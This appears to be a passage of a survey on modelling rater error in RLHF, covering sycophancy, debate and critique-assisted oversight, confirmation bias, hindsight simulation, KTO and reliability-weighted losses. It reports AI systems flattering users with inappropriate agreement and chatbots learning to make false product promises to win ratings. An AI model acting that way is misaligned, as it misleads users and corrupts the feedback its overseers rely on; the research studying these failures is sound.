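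Sycophancy can also appear without human raters. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted reward models to the preferences of AI systems that were following Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward model fitted to preferences from Google's Gemma still rewarded sycophancy. The effect was close to zero with preferences from Qwen and negative with those from GPT-OSS. Gemma might have picked up the bias from people during its own training, but replacing human raters with Gemma would not have removed it.

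The wording of instructions to an AI judge can have a similar effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* selected 20 values that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had another AI system write grading instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on the scores the judge gave under instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value.

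For all 20 values, inappropriate agreement was more common when the instructions emphasised the value than when they suppressed it, with averages of 39.9% and 36.9%. The comparison is fairly clean because only the instructions changed. But the researchers had chosen values likely to produce the effect, and 20 values picked at random produced differences in both directions.

A model can also become more sycophantic after training. In the same study, a short profile of the user placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI had also seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

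## Improving the feedback instead of modelling the rater

When confident writing misleads raters, a researcher can either correct their votes or try to collect better ones. Irving and Askell argued for collecting better votes in 2019, and developers have mostly done that.

A rater model has to estimate b, the bonus that raters' bias adds to an answer, which cannot be estimated from votes alone. Developers can instead try to improve the feedback so that b is small and training with the ordinary logistic loss recovers something close to r, the answer's real value. If they succeed, they don't need to know why raters erred. However, it is hard to tell whether b has become small, because raters who share a bias still agree with one another.

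### Critiques and debate

The simplest kind of help is a critique. An AI system lists possible faults in an answer, and the rater reads the list before voting. People's judgements usually shape the critic too. CriticGPT, a 2024 system, learned to write critiques through RLHF on errors that people had identified in code, according to *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025).

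Debate between two AI systems, which Irving and Askell had wanted to test, helps a judge only if true arguments tend to be more persuasive than false ones. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that human judges were 4% to 10% more accurate with debate than with consultancy on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Judges with mainstream beliefs gained the most, up to 15.2% on the COVID-19 claims. Sceptical judges who were initially wrong gained 4.7%, so the remaining errors still depended on judges' prior beliefs.

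In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but they still got more than four in ten judgements wrong. Debate may also help less as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games by Engels and others. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but all four methods did worse as the system grew stronger.

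### Checking an answer that is usually right

A judge who always believed the consultant in these experiments would score 50%, which is easy to beat. Real AI systems choose their own answers and are usually right, so a judge who believes them does quite well and is harder to beat. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) used this tougher comparison in *Confirmation Bias*. They knew of no published test in which human judges overseeing a frontier model had done better with an oversight method than by simply consulting the model.

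Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. Bowman's team thought cross-examining the model might have helped. But on factual questions, participants took an average of 4.5 turns in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one, and they did best when they asked nothing. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

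This strategy can look like good oversight. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-option questions and guesses the others, for a score of 70%. The model gets 75% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75, or 85%, although the person never finds a flaw in anything the model writes about an unfamiliar subject. If the model improves to 99%, the person adds only 0.4 points. (The reanalysis does not prove that participants did this, since people may also ask more about harder questions.)

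In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they estimated the probability of each option, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received six research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

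Participants scored 74% without the research questions and 73% with them. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done slightly better by trusting it every time. After their research, both groups were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. One participant wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Some of this confidence was reasonable, because finding nothing wrong with an answer after a careful search is evidence that it is right. Suppose a search exposes 30% of GPT-4's wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who is 75% confident in each answer before the search should become 81% confident in those where they find nothing wrong. Their confidence should fall to zero in the wrong answers that the search exposes. Their average confidence across all wrong answers should therefore fall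 from 75% to 57%, but in the experiment average confidence in wrong answers rose.

Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. This fits the accounts of participants, many of whom treated the lack of a contradiction as proof. Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 got only twelve of the questions wrong, and websites may be misleading on those questions too. Participants also gained less confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. Still, they erred towards whatever the AI system had said, even after 20 minutes of research. A rater model that includes only random noise would lead to wrong inferences from judgements like these.

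Better help might have worked. Experts who reviewed the research questions for GPT-4's wrong answers thought that only 39% were likely to point a non-expert in the right direction. Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and reveal little about the prospects of assisted oversight in general. The last 39 participants could earn $15 for each correct answer, but they too became more confident in wrong ones, according to the extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025). Ten people who used web search without any AI help scored 73% on average, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment.

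Debate did better in a preliminary experiment in which 192 people discussed similar questions with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time when asked directly. Half of them could first read the model's arguments for both answers, and they scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others. The arguments seemed to help on the questions that the model got wrong, with no matching loss on the rest, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. They presented both sides because psychologists had found that considering the alternative reduces confirmation bias. They therefore used a theory of human error to design the help, rather than the loss function. *Can we trust the judge*, a forum post, similarly proposes using methods from cognitive science to test debate.

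Helping raters can also introduce new errors. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small trial in which four people read the same AI-written critique of a research paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. If the critique anchored the four ratings, their closer agreement is no evidence that they were more accurate.

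### Training raters and rewording the question

Knox and colleagues had tried to make the rater model fit people better by assuming that raters judge decisions (regret) instead of immediate outcomes (partial return). *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to get people to give preferences that match the model. The researchers taught participants the rewards in a similar delivery game, so the researchers knew what each person was supposed to value. They then tried three ways to influence how participants compared two paths.

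- **Showing the numbers.** About 40 people in each group saw the partial return or the regret of each path. Their choices moved towards the matching model. This is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward.
- **Training.** Ten people per group learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised using it. Both groups' choices moved towards the model they had learned. When participants moved to a new game, the training carried over for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because calculating regret had tired them.
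- **Rewording the question.** Nine people per group saw "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The last two questions shifted choices slightly in the intended directions, but only the shift towards partial return was statistically significant.

In most cases, the rewards learned from these choices led to near-optimal driving more often than the rewards learned from the control group's choices. The exception was training people to use partial return in the original game, which made their choices fit the model better but made the learned reward worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems. Getting people to conform to a rater model therefore helps only if the model is a good one to learn from.

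This approach still needs a rater model, since the researcher has to choose one for people to follow. It also does not remove biases such as overconfidence or fear of risk, which the three models in the study leave out. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their method to be more useful for longer tasks than for single answers from a chatbot, where regret and partial return rarely differ. They also suggest deliberately asking about both outcomes and decisions, since a system can learn more from both kinds of answer than from either alone. For example, raters who judge outcomes will say that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while raters who judge decisions will say that buying the ticket was a mistake.

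If a few words can change raters' choices, asking for a preference is much like asking a survey question. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) compare RLHF with survey research in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest*. They examined OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards, looking mainly at how companies select and instruct raters. They found that current practice falls short of survey standards in several ways, including how developers define the population raters are meant to represent and whether the questions measure what they are supposed to. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly argue that developers should establish that they are measuring real preferences before deciding how to combine them.

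D'Alonzo and colleagues also compare RLHF with content moderation, because instructions to raters help determine what a chatbot may say. Better instructions can therefore only partly replace a theory of error. A developer who tells raters to mark down flattery has decided that a taste for flattery is a mistake. This is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann described, and it is harder to inspect in a rater's training materials than in a formula.

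### Feedback after the consequences

Some errors occur because raters judge advice before anyone has acted on it. A shopper may be pleased with a chatbot that promises a television with 8K resolution and change their mind when it arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the difference between the two judgements roughly as follows:

Foresight value = the average utility of the outcomes that the rater expects.

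Hindsight value = the average utility of the outcomes that a simulator produces.

Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to predict what the user will do after the conversation and what will happen as a result. The rater sees this predicted outcome before giving feedback. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the rater too optimistic, but it cannot raise the hindsight value this way if the simulator's input excludes the chatbot's claims.

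They tested the method mainly in a simulated shop, where the chatbot knew the features of three products and the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying a product that did not meet the customer's requirement had a utility of −1. Otherwise, the utility was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. For example, a customer who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 got a utility of 0.8. In training, a large Llama model took the place of the customers and raters. When a chatbot learned from immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero, but when it learned from feedback given with hindsight, both rose.

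Two hundred people then tried chatbots trained in these two ways.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the best argument for this approach. People rated the two chatbots almost equally after the conversation, so those ratings held almost no information about which one had served them better. A rater model would have needed to get that information from somewhere else. Liang and colleagues provided it by showing raters the outcome, so they did not need a theory of why customers believe false promises.

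However, their method needs a model of human behaviour, because the simulator has to predict what a customer will do with the chatbot's advice. If simulated customers are more sceptical than real ones, they will ignore lies that would have misled real people, and training will not penalise those lies. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no incentive to distort raters' expectations. This is an advantage, but if the simulator consistently overrates some kind of product, that error will still enter the reward.

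Outcomes in the shop are also unusually easy to judge, since a television either has 8K resolution or does not. The results of advice about a career or a marriage may take years to appear and have many causes. Even someone who knows the outcome can misjudge the advice, for example by faulting a sensible gamble that failed through bad luck. Liang and colleagues accept that complex situations with several stages will need more elaborate simulations.

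### AI judges, written criteria and checkable answers

For some tasks, developers can do without raters. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run tests on a piece of code. Developers can also create preferences automatically. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer has a model write one poem with this rule in the prompt and one without it, and labels the first as the better answer to the full prompt.

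When a program can check everything that matters, developers do not need to model human error. But raters' bias is also easiest to measure on these tasks. In a lecture, Lambert says that developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, such as when they ask which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. Automatic checking therefore helps least with the judgements in which rater error is hardest to identify.

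Written criteria can help with such judgements by replacing one broad question with several narrow ones, such as whether a reply corrects the user's false claim. But poorly chosen criteria can create a bias, as the instructions that rewarded "social harmony" did.

An AI judge can apply criteria cheaply and is sometimes more accurate than people. In Rahman and colleagues' study of COVID-19 and climate claims, AI judges given personas with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without personas.

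But AI judges learn from human writing and often from human votes, so they may inherit human biases. Google's Gemma, for example, has sycophantic preferences. AI judges can also lack the same information as human raters. In the shop experiment, the raters in training were AI systems, and their immediate feedback still taught the chatbot to make false promises because they had to judge before they knew the outcome.

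One safeguard is to accept an AI judge's verdict when its confidence is high and escalate the case when its confidence is low. This catches a mistake only if the judge's confidence is low when it makes one. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies this arrangement, reports errors made with high confidence, including on pairs of answers designed so that style would mislead the judge. It concludes that no automated judge should be used alone for important decisions.

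Other researchers keep people involved in training the judge. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains an AI judge to write a critique before it chooses between two answers. People write critiques for a small part of the training data, and the rest has only a label for the preferred answer. The human critiques show the judge what to look for, which a label alone cannot do. But if the writers overlooked a type of error, the judge may learn to overlook it too.

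### Practice in 2026

Developers now combine these methods. Lambert writes that many teams new to RLHF skip human preference data and use AI feedback or existing reward models, partly because collecting human data is expensive and complicated. He expects AI feedback to take over more of the work. But the companies behind the most popular models still pay professional workforces for data, and nobody outside them knows how much of their preference data comes from people rather than AI systems.

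Developers could easily apply some of the research on raters, but basic questions remain open. Lambert writes that researchers have not thoroughly studied how small interface changes affect the way people use a model. He also asks whether the person who writes a prompt should rate the answers, since someone else might be less inclined to reward flattery. Using a separate rater would be awkward in a long conversation, where the user has to choose a reply before continuing.

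D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that companies disclose too little about RLHF for outsiders to judge whose values it reflects. The lack of disclosure also makes it hard to tell whether a developer has removed raters' errors or passed them on to an AI judge. Companies increasingly use human experts to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. A person checking a model's answer on such a task is in much the same position as Recchia and colleagues' freelancers, who could not tell when GPT-4 was wrong about surgery or Lojban.

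## 2024 to 2026: prospect theory and reliability weights in the training loss

From 2024, some researchers used ideas about how people err to change the training loss itself, rather than to improve the feedback. One group used a curve from prospect theory that describes how people feel about gains and losses. Others kept the Bradley-Terry formula but let β vary between judgements, so that doubtful ones count for less.

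### Gains, losses and a reference point

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory from experiments in which people chose between gambles for money. They found that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, such as what they have now. In the 1992 version of the theory, the value of an outcome z with reference point z₀ is

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for a gain, and −λ(z₀ − z)^α for a loss.

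The typical participant had an α of 0.88 and a λ of 2.25. Because α is below 1, a second $100 adds less value than the first. Because λ is above 1, losses hurt more than equal gains please, which is called loss aversion. Someone with these typical values would turn down a coin toss that pays $200 or costs $100, and would want a prize of about $251 before accepting. (This ignores a separate part of the theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities.)

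Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a similar curve to train language models. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from individual answers that someone has marked good or bad, for instance with a thumbs-up button. Companies can collect these marks faster and more cheaply than comparisons between answers.

The loss for an answer y to a prompt x has these parts:

- **The outcome, s.** This is log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), or how much more likely training has made the answer. It takes the place of the money in a gamble.
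- **The reference point, z₀.** This is the KL divergence between the model and its starting point, which is the average of s over the model's own answers.
- **The curve, σ.** The logistic function replaces the power α, which made training numerically unstable. It also flattens out for large gains and large losses.
- **The steepness, τ.** A larger τ makes the curve flatten sooner. Ethayarajh and colleagues write β for it and describe it as risk aversion, but in practice it works much like the KL coefficient in direct preference optimisation.
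- **The weights, λ_D and λ_U.** These set how much desirable and undesirable answers count.

The value of an answer is then

v = λ_D σ(τ(s − z₀)) if the answer is marked good, and
v = λ_U σ(τ(z₀ − s)) if it is marked bad.

The loss is the answer's weight minus v, averaged over the data. Suppose τ is 0.1, both weights are 1, and training has doubled the probability of a good answer, so that s is 0.69. If z₀ is 0.2, v is σ(0.049), or 0.51. If the model has shifted just as much on its other answers, z₀ is also 0.69 and v falls back to 0.50. A change that shifts all answers equally therefore does not reduce the loss.

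The flat ends of the curve have an effect similar to the 10% lapse term from 2017. When τ(s − z₀) is −5 for an answer marked good, the weight on that answer's gradient is less than 3% of its maximum, so KTO in effect treats the mark as a probable mistake. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that KTO may also ignore correct answers that are hard to learn.

### KTO against direct preference optimisation

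Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO against direct preference optimisation on the same data by splitting each comparison into a good answer and a bad one, with GPT-4 as the judge. KTO did about as well as direct preference optimisation for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters when both methods followed ordinary training on example answers. Without that earlier step, KTO did significantly better on Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, but not on the Pythia family.

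The table shows some of their results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the UltraFeedback dataset.

| Training method | School maths | Programming | Mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | 40.0% | 30.1% | 44.1% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 30.9% | 52.6% |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5% | 30.7% | 49.0% |
| KTO with a straight line for the curve | 42.0% | 28.8% | 6.1% |
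| KTO with bad answers counting double | 47.0% | 32.2% | 30.5% |

The setting in the last row comes closest to the loss aversion Kahneman and Tversky measured, and it did worse than the standard version on two of the three tests. By default, KTO has no loss aversion, because both weights are 1. After adjusting for the number of good and bad answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of bad ones, whereas loss-averse people give more weight to losses. They suggest that bad answers might need more weight in tasks such as avoiding toxic language.

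The curve and the reference point clearly matter for training. But a benchmark of maths problems cannot test whether the curve describes raters, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say that people's judgements of text almost certainly follow a different curve. They also prove that direct preference optimisation belongs to the same broad family of "human-aware" losses as KTO, so belonging to that family cannot explain why either would outperform the other.

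Learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks does not require prospect theory either. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes Binary Classifier Optimization, which trains the model as a classifier that separates good answers from bad. Its loss is an upper bound on the loss of direct preference optimisation, so lowering it limits how large the second loss can be.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to KTO. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen models with the same data and code, changing only the training method. On school maths, KTO scored higher than direct preference optimisation at 1.5 billion parameters (51.2% against 49.1%) but lower at 7 billion (80.2% against 83.9%). Li also tested 19 alternatives to direct preference optimisation at the smaller size, including KTO and some losses designed to be robust, and none was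 significantly better. But the training pairs came from the models' own attempts at maths problems, so there were no human errors for a better model of the rater to correct.

KTO remains useful when the data does not come in pairs. *ToolRec* (2026), for example, uses it for an assistant that suggests what a user might ask next. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that KTO can work well. However, it objects that KTO has an extra setting to tune, and that training does not strictly minimise the stated loss because KTO holds z₀ fixed when it calculates each update, although z₀ changes with the model.

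### Perceived value and underlying value

*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) had already used prospect theory in preference learning. It treated the theory as a description of how people choose and used it to infer their preferences from their choices. KTO instead uses the theory to train a language model to maximise value as people perceive it.

These aims can lead to different advice. Suppose a treatment has a 60% chance of making a patient better off by 1 and a 40% chance of making them worse off by 1. Its average value is 0.2, but for a patient who weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, its perceived value is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. A system that treats loss aversion as a mistake would recommend the treatment, and one that maximises perceived value would not. The cautious advice is right if the patient would really suffer more from a loss than they would enjoy an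 equal gain. Choosing between the two systems requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

In KTO's loss, however, the gains and losses are changes in the probability of the model's own answers, and the patient's health does not appear in the formula. KTO therefore includes a curve that resembles a human bias, but it does not use the curve to explain raters' mistakes and treats each mark as correct.

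We can see what this means for a biased rater by working out the average value of one answer. If a share p of raters mark it good, both weights are 1, and u stands for τ(s − z₀), the average is

pσ(u) + (1 − p)σ(−u) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)σ(u).

This rises with u whenever p is above one half, so training makes the answer more likely if most raters approve of it. In the earlier example of a bias towards flattery, 73% of raters picked the flattering answer and 27% the accurate one. KTO would make the flattering answer more likely and the accurate one less likely, as the ordinary methods do.

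Ethayarajh and colleagues consider it an advantage that KTO favours the majority's choice when votes conflict. They prove that direct preference optimisation can leave a model favouring the minority's choice if the starting model favoured it strongly enough. With τ at 0.1 and a vote of 60 to 40, this happens when the starting model favours the minority's choice by more than 58 to 1. In the same situation, a KTO update moves the model towards the majority's choice. This helps if the minority's votes are noise, but not if most raters share a bias. Ethayarajh and colleagues also say that always favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

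In *Humanline*, a follow-up to KTO, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) added the part of prospect theory that KTO had left out, in which people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. In their example, a gamble has a 60% chance of paying $50 and a 20% chance of paying $100, but a person might treat these chances as 50% and 30%. They argue that a training method should choose its examples according to what people think the model is likely to write.

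Their method makes two changes to an existing loss. It limits how far the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) can move before the loss stops responding, and it regularly updates the reference model. Liu and colleagues prove that a similar limit, which common reinforcement-learning methods use to keep training stable, is a special case of the distortion in prospect theory.

Models trained on fresh samples of their own writing normally follow instructions better than models trained on a fixed dataset. In these experiments, their win rates were 1.3 to 1.6 times as high. With the two changes, training on a fixed dataset did about as well as training on fresh samples. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, but closing the gap also required the limits.

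This is hard to credit to psychology, because the method also helped with maths problems, where an answer is right or wrong whatever people think of its probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception may still matter because the reasoning is in human language. A simpler explanation is that both changes make training more stable. Liu and colleagues did not measure how people perceive the probabilities of text, and assumed that the distortion has the same shape as it does for money.

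### Votes that count for less

A different approach keeps the aim of finding out what raters value. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, adjusted the Bradley-Terry formula for how well a rater's judgement is likely to match the rater's own values. If a person lacks the knowledge to judge a question, their vote says less about what they want. We can write this by giving each comparison i its own β:

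P(A over B) = σ(βᵢ(r(A) − r(B))).

According to a later paper by Tiffany Horter and others, the signals for setting β can include the time a rater spends, their clicks, or a model's prediction of how hard the comparison is.

Changing β for every comparison only rescales the rewards, but changing it for some comparisons can alter what the reward model learns. Suppose that 88% of raters pick the accurate answer on subjects they know and 55% do on unfamiliar subjects, with equal numbers of questions of each kind. A reward model that uses β = 1 for every comparison and gives accuracy the same value on all subjects will fit the overall share of about 72%, which puts that value at 0.92. If β is instead 0.1 on unfamiliar subjects, a value of 2 fits both groups of votes, since σ(2) is 88% and σ(0.2) is 55%. The near-even votes on unfamiliar subjects then no longer lower the estimate of how much raters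 value accuracy.

Lowering β on unfamiliar subjects can even limit the harm from a systematic bias. If fluent falsehoods persuade so many raters that only 45% pick the accurate answer on those subjects, the fitted value of accuracy is 0.69 with β = 1 for all subjects, but 1.9 with the lower β. The improvement depends on the familiar subjects, where raters' votes show that they value accuracy. With only unfamiliar subjects, the reward model would still score the false answer higher at any positive β.

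Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan tested their adjustment in settings where raters were likely to be unreliable. The resulting models gave more weight to factuality and other important qualities than models from existing methods did.

### An AI judge that looks for biased labels

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, May 2026) based the weight on the answer the rater chose. One of its examples is a puzzle about Linda, a woman who studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But someone who knows statistics might avoid the mistake, and a tricky question is no reason to ignore that person's vote.

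In their method, an AI judge reads the question, the answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the chance, D, that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The weight is then

β = σ(k(θ − D)).

The threshold θ is the value of D at which the weight is one half, and k sets how sharply the weight falls as D rises. In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. A label with D = 0.3 therefore has a weight of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 has a weight of 0.05, so the formula works almost like a filter that drops labels with D above 0.40.

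For this experiment, the researchers used about 29,000 multiple-choice test cases covering 29 biases, such as anchoring. They reduced each case to two options, the least biased and the most biased, and treated the least biased as correct. They then simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one, trained a reward model on these labels, and used it to train Mistral 7B with reinforcement learning.

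Before training, the model picked the correct answer 42.4% of the time. The table shows how training changed this.

| Biased labels for each correct label | Accuracy with β fixed at 1 | Accuracy with the judge's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The model trained with a fixed weight was almost always wrong in the three-to-one case, even though a quarter of the labels were correct. A reward model trained on labels in this ratio scores the biased answer higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. The researchers used a KL coefficient of 0.04, so by the earlier formula for reinforcement learning, the best possible model under that reward multiplies the odds of the biased answer by e²⁷. Other fixed values of β and random values gave similarly poor results.

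We can also work out how good the weights have to be. Let g be the reward of the correct answer minus that of the biased one, and let w₁ and w₂ be the weights of correct and biased labels. For one correct label and three biased ones, the loss is

−log σ(w₁g) − 3 log σ(−w₂g).

At g = 0 its slope is (3w₂ − w₁)/2, so the reward model learns to score the correct answer higher only if w₁ is more than three times w₂. The weights of 0.95 and 0.05 easily meet this condition, but weights from a judge that could barely tell the two kinds of label apart would not.

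A smaller experiment used 205 questions. Its judge, ChatGPT 5.2, correctly identified the more biased answer 98% of the time. The trained model got 49.2% of the test questions right, compared with about 10% for a fixed weight. It scored 8.3 points above the untrained model, but with only 21 test questions the difference was not statistically significant.

Horter and colleagues tested on the smaller set whether the weight should depend on the rater's choice. A weight based only on the question gave 9.4% accuracy, no better than a fixed weight, while one based only on the chosen answer gave 54.6%. They consider this a weakness of methods that lower β for a whole situation. But every question in the test was designed to provoke a bias, so the reward model had few easy questions from which to learn what raters value. The adjustment by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan should do better where raters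 know some subjects well.

### What the weights cannot do

A low weight removes a biased label instead of reversing it. If D is 0.99, the label's weight is close to zero and the vote has almost no effect. But when there are only two options, near-certainty that bias led the rater to choose the wrong one is strong evidence for the other.

Losses for flipped labels can use this evidence. They assume that each recorded vote has some chance, ε, of being the wrong way round:

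P(vote for A) = (1 − ε)σ(g) + εσ(−g), where g is r(A) − r(B).

If ε, the chance that a vote is flipped, is 0.5, the vote carries no information, and if ε is 0.9, a vote for B is evidence for A. Label smoothing uses a single small ε for all the data, whereas Xu, Ye and colleagues developed a version of direct preference optimisation in which ε varies between comparisons. ε is hard to estimate because if 75% of votes go to B, B may be better, or A may be better and most of the votes flipped.

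Flipping votes would also be risky outside tests like these. A rater who likes a confident tone may pick an answer that is both confident and correct, and flipping that vote would favor an answer that is no better. A rater model needs to estimate how much the tone added, as in r + b, which neither a weight nor a flip probability does. Weighting votes also wastes information that mistakes can reveal, such as how much Chan and colleagues' short-sighted driver cared about speed.

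The method needs questions with known answers too. Horter and colleagues chose k and θ in their main experiment by checking which values best separated correct preferences from biased ones. They also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find out whether the judge had it backwards. For some biases it tended to call the correct answer the more biased one, and the researchers reversed its scores. Without this step, the biased labels would have received the higher weights. (In the smaller experiment they set θ without using the answers, by taking the median score, and did not have to reverse any scores.)

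Shah and colleagues needed tasks with known rewards for the same reason, and their system learned the bias from those tasks. Horter and colleagues' judge starts with much more information, because its training text presumably covers a lot of psychology. This is close to the optimistic case Armstrong described in 2020, in which people label a few examples of bias and a system uses psychology papers to work out the rest.

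The results support that hope for only some biases. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for all 21 biases that the judge could identify more than 85% of the time. For the four where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues note that performance did not get worse with these poor judges, but a fixed weight had already brought average accuracy down to 1.8%, so it could hardly fall further.

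They also added random errors to the judge's scores. When the judge was right only 57% of the time, they measured the weights' benefit as still 1.12 times the damage, which may not be enough when biased labels outnumber correct ones by three to one. However, they compared only the weights and did not retrain the model.

Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system risks paternalism when it overrides people's stated preferences, but say they do this only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. That is a good defence for the Linda puzzle, which has a logically correct answer, but a weaker one when a rater prefers a gentle correction to a blunt one. If the judge treats that preference as a bias, the rater's vote will count for less, even if the rater values courtesy. If the judge shares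 a bias with the raters, it will give their biased votes full weight.

### Estimating each rater's expertise

Some methods assign a β to each rater instead of each comparison. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* estimates each crowdworker's competence together with the value of the options. Someone who clicks at random to earn money faster would have a β near zero. Statisticians have worked on such problems since at least the 1970s, and *Modeling Annotator Expertise*, from 2010, already allowed a person to be reliable on some items and unreliable on others.

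These methods usually alternate between two steps. The algorithm uses its current estimates to judge how likely each label is to be correct, then uses those probabilities to improve the estimates. Suppose a rater is right 80% of the time and picks an answer that the current model gives only a 30% chance of being better. The chance that the label is correct is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

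*RE-PO* (2025) applies this idea to language models, using the probability as the label's weight in training. It improved direct preference optimisation and three related methods on two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) also treats disputed comparisons differently from unanimous ones.

Without known answers, however, such an algorithm can estimate a rater's reliability only from how well their votes match everyone else's. If three out of four raters fall for confident wording, their votes will agree, and the one who checks the facts will look unreliable. The algorithm may then give the most weight to the raters who share the bias.

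*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) comes closer to the older models of human error. It assumes that demonstrator i acts with precision βᵢ on a distorted reward, r + εᵢ, where εᵢ is a bias and not the chance of a flipped label. This model can represent a person who is consistent but wants slightly the wrong thing, which a reliability weight alone cannot. The algorithm fits the shared reward and each demonstrator's errors together.

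Beliaev and Pedarsani's method still cannot identify an error that everyone makes, because the model predicts the same behaviour if the error is treated as part of the reward r, as with the bias towards copied text. So they prove only that the true reward is one of several that fit best. They also tested the method on demonstrations of tasks, not judgements of text.

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, simulated unreliable raters using small language models and people with limited time. They used the raters' comparisons to improve the example answers the model learns from, instead of reweighting the comparisons.

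### What response times could add

The time a rater takes could help with a problem that comparisons alone leave open, which is that only the product of β and the gap in value affects the choice. In a standard psychological account, the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. Let v be the speed at which evidence builds up for the better option, and a the threshold. Then

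P(better option) = σ(2av), and average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av).

Suppose one rater has v = 0.5 and a = 1, and another has v = 0.25 and a = 2. Both pick the better option 73% of the time, so a researcher can't distinguish them by their votes alone. But the second rater takes four times as long on average. With response times, the researcher can tell that the second rater sees a smaller difference between the options (lower v) and is more cautious (higher a).

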